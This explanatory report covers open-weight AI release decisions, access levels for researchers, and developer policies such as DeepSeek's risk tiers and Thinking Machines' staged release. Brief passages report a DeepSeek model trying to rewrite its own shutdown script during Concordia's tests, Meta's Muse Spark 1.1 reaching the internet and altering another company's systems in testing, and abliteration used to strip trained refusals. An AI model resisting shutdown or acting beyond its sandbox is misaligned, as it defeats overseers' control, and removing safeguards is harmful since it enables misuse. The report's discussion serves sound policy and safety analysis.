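# Restricting or withdrawing open-weight AI models, and guaranteeing researchers a minimum of access

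## Open weights, hosted models and the levels of access between them

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Producing them takes a long and expensive training run. Some developers publish the weights, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called open-weight. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer hosted access, which means people use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one program send requests to another.

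The term "open-weight" implies less access than "open source". Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code, so people who download the model can run and change it but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

A developer can set different rules for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built its reputation on free downloads, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that does so. Under the policy, approval to host a model does not include approval to publish its weights, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The rules differ because of what the developer and the user can each do with the weights.

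### What a person can do with the weights

The simplest way to use an open-weight model is to run it on one's own machines, with no account and no internet connection. Prompts stay on those machines, and the model doesn't change unless the user changes it. A hospital with patient records has good reason to want this, and so does someone writing malware who wants to avoid being monitored.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. They also have access to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers who try to explain why a model behaves as it does need to read these numbers and often to alter them.

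As a safeguard, developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, but this behavior is encoded in the weights, so anyone who can edit them can remove it. One common method is called abliteration. CBS News (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That count shows how routine the edit has become, but not how dangerous the edited models are. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, through fine-tuning unrelated to safety.

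Being able to run a model without another company's safeguards also has legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators first tried closed models. Those models' guardrails wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators switched to open-weight models.

All this assumes that the downloader can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost of running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At the model's original precision, each weight takes two bytes, so the weights fill 810 gigabytes of memory. The longest prompts it accepts need another 123 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip for data centres, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when the paper was written. Running the model with the longest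 prompts would therefore take twelve chips, costing about $300,000 before servers and electricity. Renting avoids the upfront cost, and small models run on a personal computer, but a free download of the largest models can be worth very little to a university group with no hardware budget. The paper therefore separates release (whether a component is available) from access (whether a given person can use it).

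### What a provider can do only while it keeps them

Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, which gives the provider nearly all of its control. It can keep records and search them for misuse, filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit how many requests a user sends, fix a weakness for all users at once, and close accounts. These service-layer safeguards run on the provider's servers, around the model, so a downloaded copy does not include them. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, relied on them in 2026 when it banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

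Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that with open weights such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". This is right for filters and account bans, but a little strong for refusals trained into the weights, which remain in the downloaded model and will stop a casual user who has not looked for an edited version. DeepSeek's policy accounts for this difference by planning to test any model being considered for download with the company's service-layer protections switched off.

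Hosting has weaknesses too. Users can prompt closed models into answering requests they are meant to refuse. Solaiman and colleagues point out that where a provider sells fine-tuning, customers can also override a closed model's guardrails without having its weights. Hosting has drawbacks for honest users as well, because the provider can read what they send and may replace the model without notice, which can disrupt an experiment in progress.

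### The levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access, where public debate tends to use only "open" and "closed". The levels, drawn from releases between 2018 and 2022, are fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. As systems become more open, outsiders can study them better but developers have less control over them.

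Her scale needs some adjustment here. Staged release is more a way of moving between levels than a level of its own, and many forms of access have since developed between a plain API and a download. The order below reflects those changes and leaves out the fully closed system, which no outsider can use.

| Level | What the user gets | A task it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | A text box on a website | Trying by hand whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice |
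| API | Automated queries, sometimes with the probabilities behind each output | Scoring the model on thousands of test questions |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Further training on the user's own examples, on the provider's servers | Adapting the model to a language it handles poorly |
| Remote access to internals | Permission to run code on activations and other internals, with no way to copy the weights | Searching for an internal pattern that accompanies false answers |
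| Gated weights | A download for approved people, or under a signed licence | Analysing confidential records on an approved laboratory's own machines |
| Open weights | A download for everyone | Publishing an adapted version for strangers to build on |
| Open weights with data and code | The download plus the material that went into it | Retraining the model, or checking whether it saw the test questions in training |

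Levels of access vary between companies and between a single company's models. By July 2025, Google had published the weights of Gemma 3, which was not its most capable model, and OpenAI was selling reinforcement learning fine-tuning through a public API, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, object that a single spectrum of access suggests that usefulness and risk rise smoothly from one end to the other for every task. They would ask separately which part of the model is accessible, what a person may do with it, and which group that person belongs to. Gated weights show why these questions should be separate. Gating restricts who can download the model, whereas most other levels differ in what people can do with it, so a gated download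 gives far more access than a public API to far fewer people. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical barrier to downloads, because approved researchers can pass files to colleagues, though she thinks it still slows the spread.

Professional model testers use another set of terms, borrowed from software security. With black-box access, a tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect its weights, activations and gradients (how a small change to each weight would alter the result). Grey-box access is any partial access between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

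They also described an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, the fourth row of the table above. The tester sends code to the provider, which runs it on the model and returns the results, so the weights stay on the provider's servers. In their comparison of techniques, this permits every attack, interpretability method and kind of fine-tuning that full white-box access permits, but the tester cannot copy the weights. If that holds up in practice, researchers could do much of what they want without downloading the weights, and a good part of the dispute over open weights would be about who will build and pay for the interface.

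Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a tester who can read activations and gradients has a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model, possibly even weights. They think providers can reduce this risk with controlled interfaces or visits to the provider's premises. They are more cautious about cryptographic and hardware tools that would let outsiders compute on a model without seeing it, and expect that these tools must first become more efficient on large computations. They also treat the duration of access as separate from its depth, and note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI regards 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

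People who use the box vocabulary disagree about what each box includes. Casper and colleagues, for example, list fine-tuning under white-box access. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on one's own data under grey-box access, and reserve white-box for testers who can also change how the model is scored during training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning outside the boxes, with source code and company documents. A law guaranteeing researchers "grey-box access" would therefore have three different meanings. RUSI, a British defence think tank, wants developers and evaluators to agree on one set of terms, as it explains in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Until then, it seems safer to name the operations, as Bucknall and Trager do in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023): sampling outputs, fine-tuning,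 inspecting internals, modifying internals, and receiving information about how the developer made the model.

### Withholding, delaying, staging and withdrawing

News reports often say that a company has "closed" a model. The word can cover four acts with quite different consequences.

A developer withholds weights when it decides not to publish them. It may still sell access to the model, as OpenAI began doing with GPT-3 through an API in 2020. A developer delays release when it still intends to publish the weights but postpones the date. Outsiders can't easily tell a delay with no new date from withholding, and one can turn into the other without any announcement.

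Staging means widening access in steps, with time between them to look for harm. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while its staff and outside partners studied possible misuse. Staging works only if nobody gets wider access before the developer grants it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

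Withdrawing an open-weight model means that the developer, or a website that hosts the file, takes down weights that were already public. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the usual example. *The problem with DeepSeek* (2025), from the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that people discovered after the model's release that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and that copies still circulate widely even though it was eventually taken down. Closing a hosted service, by contrast, stops people from using that service, as happened in 2022 when Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of launching it.

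One policy can contain several of these acts. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek's policy allows the company to release some models in stages. If the company cannot show a sufficient margin of safety for one of its strongest models, the policy also allows it to postpone releasing the weights, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities.

Publication is hard to reverse because a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer's servers. The developer cannot switch it off or force a repair on the people who hold copies, and usually does not know who they are. Özcan and colleagues describe this as having "no undo button". A developer that withholds weights by mistake can still publish them later.

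### The access floor

Each of the four acts a developer can choose leaves some people with less access than an open release would have given them. An access floor is a minimum level of access to a model that a defined group is guaranteed, whatever the developer decides about open release. For example, a floor might entitle university researchers to run code on a model's internals remotely, or small firms to use an API on stable terms. It would not oblige anyone to publish weights.

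Current practice does not give researchers a binding guarantee of access. In 2025 Anthropic gave safety researchers API credits, typically $1,000, under its standard usage policies. These credits are useful, but Anthropic can stop providing them at any time. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside access to the leading closed systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to a black-box API.

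The right minimum level of access is open to argument. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least that an informative audit requires. Bucknall and Trager's standard is "minimal sufficient access", the least that a given piece of research needs, which varies a great deal. Their interviews and review of published work suggest that many evaluations need little more than sampling, while interpretability work often has to inspect and change internals. The essay *Model access for third-parties* proposes a more demanding standard, parity, under which outside safety researchers would have roughly the same access as a laboratory's own employees. A fixed minimum is easier to promise than parity, but it goes out of date sooner because it doesn't rise when employees get better access.

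"Researchers" here means people outside the developer who study a model and report on it: academics, independent researchers, staff of non-profit organisations, and companies that evaluate models for others. RUSI (2026) draws a similar line in its work on third-party access and leaves out regulators and law enforcement, who have legal powers of their own. Someone must still decide who qualifies, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers set up an access programme with an independent mediator. "Smaller actors" are organisations that build on models but could not train a comparable one themselves, such as start-ups, small software firms, local public bodies and charities. Their needs only partly overlap with those of researchers. An interpretability group may need a model's activations for six weeks, while a small firm may never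 look at activations but need the same version of the model for years at a price it can afford.

Two questions follow. When should a developer hold weights back? And when it does, what is owed to the people who lose access?

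## How developers decide to withhold, delay or stage an open release

Few developers have written down how they choose which models to publish. DeepSeek did so on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models might cause. Thinking Machines, an American company, had published a looser procedure in July. Most others have announced decisions one at a time, often with a sentence or two of explanation, which makes it harder to tell safety reasons from commercial ones.

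### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy starts with a commitment to keep publishing weights. Guancha (观察者网), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), lists the company's reasons: open weights speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and let users keep their data on their own machines and depend less on one supplier. DeepSeek asks which release channel suits a given model, and under what conditions, rather than treating openness as a risk in itself.

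DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas. The first is whether the model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The second is whether it makes a chemical or biological weapon easier to design, obtain or release. The third is harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large populations, or swaying people whose decisions affect many others. The fourth is loss of control, in which a system drifts from its intended goals and escapes human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek includes self-replication and self-improvement in this fourth area.

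In each area DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model of the day and with the leading closed models. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can host it and publish its weights after standard checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse it against the company's red lines, reduce the risks it finds and get its ethics committee's approval. Before publishing the weights it must also test the model without service-layer safeguards and consider a staged release.
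- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis confirms a sufficient safety margin, which the company must document internally.

A red line is the point at which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable, and the safety margin is the gap between that point and the risk that remains after mitigation. Guancha reports that DeepSeek took its approach from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework has five types of red line across the four areas, and describes each risk by the setting in which the model is used, the source of the threat and the ability the model provides. For a cyber model, that means asking where it would run, who might misuse it and what they could then do.

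The policy sets no numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same test results show a large enough margin. Relying on judgement is defensible, because nobody can reliably convert a benchmark score into a probability of a successful attack. But it leaves a lot of discretion at the level where the stakes are highest.

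DeepSeek's tests cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the mitigations work, according to Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The test without service-layer safeguards applies at every level, not only at L2, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng [程], 2026). ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia's tests a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have underestimated the downloadable version's rate by a factor of more than three.

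DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve any open-weight release at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires safety evaluation teams to be independent of release management teams, but this separation is weaker at final approval because product and operations staff sit on the committee. The committee can weigh risks against benefits, such as letting defenders run a capable model on their own networks. DeepSeek plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

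DeepSeek promises a model card, a short public document about a model, with every release. For future models, the card must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. This would be a real change in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). But DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, so outsiders could not check the company's claim to have found one.

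### An invented model at L3

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is weak in biology and very strong in cyber. The scores below are made up and range from 0 to 100. A real assessment would draw on many tests and on expert judgement.

| Risk area | Invented model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cyberattacks | 74 | 58 | 72 | L3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 25 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
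| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 48 | 66 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 36 | 44 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek rates each area separately, and the invented model's cyber score puts it at L3 in that area. Judged by averages, the model would look like a routine L1 release, since it averages about 46 and the open scores average about 49. The strictest level applies to the whole download because the weights come as one package, and DeepSeek can't publish the harmless biology ability while withholding the dangerous cyber ability.

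Hosting the model is a separate decision. DeepSeek's staff can count filters, monitoring and account bans as reducing the risk, and they might reasonably conclude that the hosted model does not cross the red lines. Customers would then use it through the website and the API.

To assess a release of the weights, the evaluators turn those safeguards off and repeat the tests in all four areas. If the model then broke into a typical company network in half of its attempts, the committee would need documented evidence that this still left a sufficient margin below the cyber red line, and it is hard to see where that evidence would come from. Without it, DeepSeek would have to hold the weights back or change the model.

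Suppose the company retrains the model and its cyber score falls to 55. It is now weaker than the strongest open model in cyber, so it drops to L1 in that area. But its manipulation score keeps it at L2, and the committee must still approve the release. The level can also fall without any retraining. If a rival launched a closed model that scored 85 in cyber, the original version would drop from L3 to L2, although it would be no less dangerous.

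### A policy that disappeared from the website

On 4 December, a day after publication, Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website. Guancha described the contents from copies that social media users had saved, and gave no reason for the removal. A ChinaTechNews article dated 6 December treats the policy as current and does not mention the removal. No one had reported by then that DeepSeek had put the document back.

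DeepSeek may have been correcting the document or reconsidering the policy. Either way, the policy's status is uncertain, and customers who want to hold the company to its conditions can cite only saved copies.

### Why DeepSeek might restrict its best models

DeepSeek says its reason is safety, and events give this some support. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg, November).

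The policy also makes an exception to a promise that previously had none. According to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* in the Russian newspaper АиФ, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company would open even its strongest models, and that he saw no benefit in ByteDance keeping its model closed. АиФ relied on Russian retellings of the meeting, so his exact words are uncertain.

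Others see commercial and legal motives. Inc. Russia points out that customers would depend more on DeepSeek's own cloud service if its best models stayed closed. In January 2025 the company released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell a model, so other cloud companies could offer R1 without paying DeepSeek. They couldn't do the same with a closed flagship model. But DeepSeek would also give up its openness, which has been its main advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers who need to run a model privately could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot.

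Actualno attributes the policy to a shift in official Chinese thinking. In September 2026 China's standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. Draft export controls followed in October. The timing makes it plausible that government pressure played a part, but there is no direct evidence that the government instructed DeepSeek. The company has not announced that it will close any particular model (Exame, 2026). How it handles the first L3 candidate will be better evidence of its motives than the text of the policy.

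### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026), which organises the decision around whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it.

The question about the model covers what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. This part of the procedure resembles DeepSeek's. The question about the ecosystem covers whether organisations can patch their systems before attackers reach them or catch an attack in progress, and whether researchers have built tools that use AI to strengthen defences. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore become acceptable next year if defences improve.

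Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders learn to cope with capable models by working with them, but that each extension of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It proposes widening access in stages, with options such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers and access for defenders it has vetted. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, then use what it learns to decide on the next. The stages also have to be short, because defenders learn little from spending a year studying a model that attackers have already replaced with a better one.

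The decision was easier for Inkling, because neither version was among the most capable models available. The company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Inkling handles images and audio as well as text, and users can customise it, so the company also considered whether these features would make an existing harmful ability easier to use.

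Its own staff tested both models' weapons knowledge and offensive cyber skills, checking whether the models could apply what they knew in realistic settings. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks in which the model uses software tools, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

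Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to see how harmful the models could become. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

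Inkling was therefore only a light test of the procedure. When a model is no more dangerous than what people can already download, the readiness of the ecosystem hardly affects the decision. Readiness would matter much more for a model well ahead of its open rivals, but for that case Thinking Machines gives only a general direction, with nothing like DeepSeek's levels. The company also has a commercial interest in openness, since it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. This interest makes the outside testers more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the company's own tests.

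### OpenAI's staging of GPT-2 and delays to gpt-oss

OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 seven years earlier. It held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, from February to November 2019, and said it was worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports what OpenAI learned during the staged release of GPT-2. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, later wrote the scale of access levels. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. On a ten-point scale, the largest version's text scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the top two as one reason to release the largest. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, found that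 extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI published the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Two Brown University graduates had published a replication of the largest version of GPT-2 in August, so by November OpenAI was protecting little by withholding it. Critics at the time accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. It did get publicity, but that motive doesn't explain the months of partner research or the eventual free release. The free release is even harder to reconcile with a plan to sell GPT-2.

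OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models twice. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he postponed the release to later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. In July he postponed it again, without a new date, because OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI published two models on 5 August, after tests that included versions its staff had deliberately trained to be harmful.

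Only the July delay had a stated safety reason. OpenAI did carry out the extra tests, and it published its methods and results. It may also have wanted time to improve its own model, since Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight competitor, on the same day that Altman announced the delay. In mid-July, people outside OpenAI could not have known that it would complete the tests and publish the results, and they had only Altman's word on whether the delay would be short or indefinite.

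### Z.ai, Alibaba and Meta in 2026

Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese company Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it opened the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. This is close to what Thinking Machines means by preparing the ecosystem, in which defenders get time to act before everybody gets the model. The compromise is attractive because researchers and small firms have to wait only a short time. However, a warning protects only the organisations that receive it and act on it, and people can go on using the model to find new flaws for years after the review. Z.ai's approach looks like a genuine safety measure, and there is less reason to suspect a commercial motive because the company did publish the weights.

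Alibaba's motive is less clear. In November it presented the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. According to Guancha, it had also joined Tencent in promising to reduce the cyberattack abilities of its advanced models to limit the risk from open release, and withholding the weights may have been part of that effort. Ding and Anderson place the decision among a series of changes that followed the Chinese government's proposal to restrict exports of dangerous AI tools, which suggests a legal motive. Tencent and Moonshot faced the same proposal and chose to weaken their models' cyber abilities.

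But Alibaba had withheld the weights of flagship models before any of this. It offered Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September only as hosted models, while publishing the weights of smaller models. It still publishes smaller models, and TechNode listed the opening of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and free small models attract developers who may later pay for the hosted flagship. This pattern predates the export proposal by more than a year and a half, so commercial motives explain it at least as well as safety does. New legal pressure may have strengthened a choice Alibaba was already making.

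Meta changed course more visibly. It had published the weights of its Llama models for years, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness cost Meta little because its business wasn't selling access to models. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model, Axios reported. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times.

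Zuckerberg had already given reasons for withholding models in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most people to run and that sharing them might mainly help competitors, so critics didn't have to infer the commercial motive. Neither remark was specifically about Muse Spark, and Meta could use them to justify closing almost any model.

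### What triggers a restriction, and who decides

The cases differ most in how much an outsider could have predicted. Someone with DeepSeek's policy and a set of test results could at least guess which models would face a restriction, but would mostly have had to wait for Alibaba or Meta to announce theirs.

| Case | What triggers a restriction | Who decides | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
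| DeepSeek, policy of December 2026 | L2 or L3 in any of four risk areas | An ethics committee of at least seven, mainly from the company's own teams | Weights it approves, with a model card giving risks and reasons; no promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Material risk beyond existing open models, or an unprepared ecosystem | The company, after tests by its staff and four outside organisations | Weights and an account of the tests |
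| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Fear of deceptive or abusive text at scale | OpenAI, using research by outside partners | Weights in four steps, with reports on misuse |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | An unspecified research advance in June 2025; unfinished safety tests in July | OpenAI | Weights of two models, with safety test results |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Vulnerabilities that organisations needed time to fix | Z.ai | Weights, after warning organisations |
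| Alibaba, flagship Qwen | Unclear: cyber risk, expected export rules and cloud sales all fit | Alibaba | Weights of smaller models |
| Meta, Muse | Safety concerns and help to competitors, on Zuckerberg's general account | Meta | Muse Glimmer's weights, but not Muse Spark's |

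## The case for withholding the most dangerous models

Developers who hold weights back for safety reasons rely on much the same argument, whether or not they spell it out. It concerns only the most capable models, and most people who make it are glad to see weaker ones published. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can take weights back after a developer publishes them.
2. People who download a model can remove its safeguards.
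3. Some abilities could let a few people cause mass harm.
4. Defenders need time to prepare for those abilities.
5. Developers should therefore keep weights above some level of danger closed until they can show that publishing them is safe.

The conclusion puts the burden of proof on the developer, mainly because of the first premise. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that critics should have to show a model is dangerous before anyone withholds it.

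### Why irreversibility favours waiting

A developer cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, but it can still publish a harmless one that it initially withheld. It therefore makes sense to accept some drawbacks from waiting in order to avoid a dangerous release.

Some invented numbers show how large that cost could reasonably be. Suppose an open release would be worth $50 million a month to its users and further testing would take three months, so that waiting costs $150 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model would enable an attack costing $100 billion, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. If the tests would catch half of all dangerous models, waiting avoids $500 million of expected harm and is well worth it. In general, waiting pays when

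d × p × H > b × t

where d is the chance that testing catches a dangerous model, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H is the harm it would do, b is the monthly benefit of release and t is the number of months. With these numbers, the tests need to catch only 15% of dangerous models.

Delaying a release isn't always worthwhile. If the developer learns nothing during the delay, it is a pure loss. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, withholding avoids much less harm. So the fact that a release can't be undone is a good reason to delay it while somebody tests the model, but a poor reason to keep the weights closed indefinitely.

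A licence doesn't restore the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military work, which its licence prohibited. They also argue that the lack of any catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, since the lack of catastrophe is some evidence that the models already in circulation are safe. But it is weak evidence about much more capable models, and developers who wait for clear evidence of harm will get it too late to act on it.

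### Which premise carries the most weight

The second premise, that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by editing it, is the least controversial. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within months of OpenAI publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, people had produced hundreds of versions without its refusals. Researchers may yet find safeguards that survive editing. If they do, this premise will be false and much of the argument will fail.

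The third premise matters most. The first two are true of every open-weight model, even harmless ones, so they aren't enough to justify withholding a particular model. That case depends on what the model would let people do once they had removed its safeguards.

People who hold this view worry most about biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that capable models might help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even if it went well, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. A single successful attack would require defenders to develop, manufacture and distribute a countermeasure to whole populations.

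This argument is about future models, and the evidence on how close they are to being this dangerous is mixed. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports, from the American National Academies and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Both concluded that AI systems of the time could not fully automate the creation of a biological threat and that users still needed substantial expertise. RAND was much more worried than the National Academies about how quickly general-purpose models were approaching expert performance. Models have improved greatly since then, so the limits that both reports found may no longer hold.

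The case is less clear in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws and can sometimes fix them in hours. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), says the argument for restricting weights is much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at attacking systems.

Some repairs also take far longer than a software patch. In December 2026, three American government bodies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi took this as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, and thought some of the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. On this view, the lead gives defenders time to replace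 vulnerable systems before everyone can download the means to attack them.

Mishcon de Reya objects that closed weights may delay the long-term outcome but do not change it, because capabilities spread anyway. Supporters of withholding can accept most of this. If a hospital network needs a year to replace its old software, a year's delay is useful even though the model eventually gets out. The objection does count against anyone who treats withholding as a substitute for such upgrades.

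### Anthropic's position in July 2026

Anthropic set out its position during an argument about Chinese open-weight models. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot that nearly matched American models at a fraction of the cost, had prompted talk of restrictions in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang led an open letter against such restrictions, and PPC Land counted 77 organisations among its signatories. Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

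On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by Amodei denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that helps businesses, developers and researchers.

His greatest concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He considered open weights irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its own army. His second concern was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could add to these risks, because developers can't easily monitor or restrict a downloaded model and can't withdraw it. But he saw no point in banning American businesses from using open-weight models,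 since businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- **Chips:** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- **Distillation:** Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities.
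- **Testing:** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with the open letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle both points, and acknowledged that new training methods might make open weights safer.

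This is milder than the conclusion of the general argument. Amodei did not propose a danger level above which weights must stay closed, and his July statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails its tests. He had been more specific a month earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared AI models to aircraft and said government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. For open weights, only the power to block is of much use. A regulator can have a company shut down a hosted model within a day, but it has to test an open-weight model before publication, while the release can still be stopped.

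### Why a failed test needs consequences

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. He opposes banning open models as a category but sees no reason to exempt them from review. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. By August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy found it absurd that deciding to publish the weights might spare the newer model the scrutiny a closed one would face.

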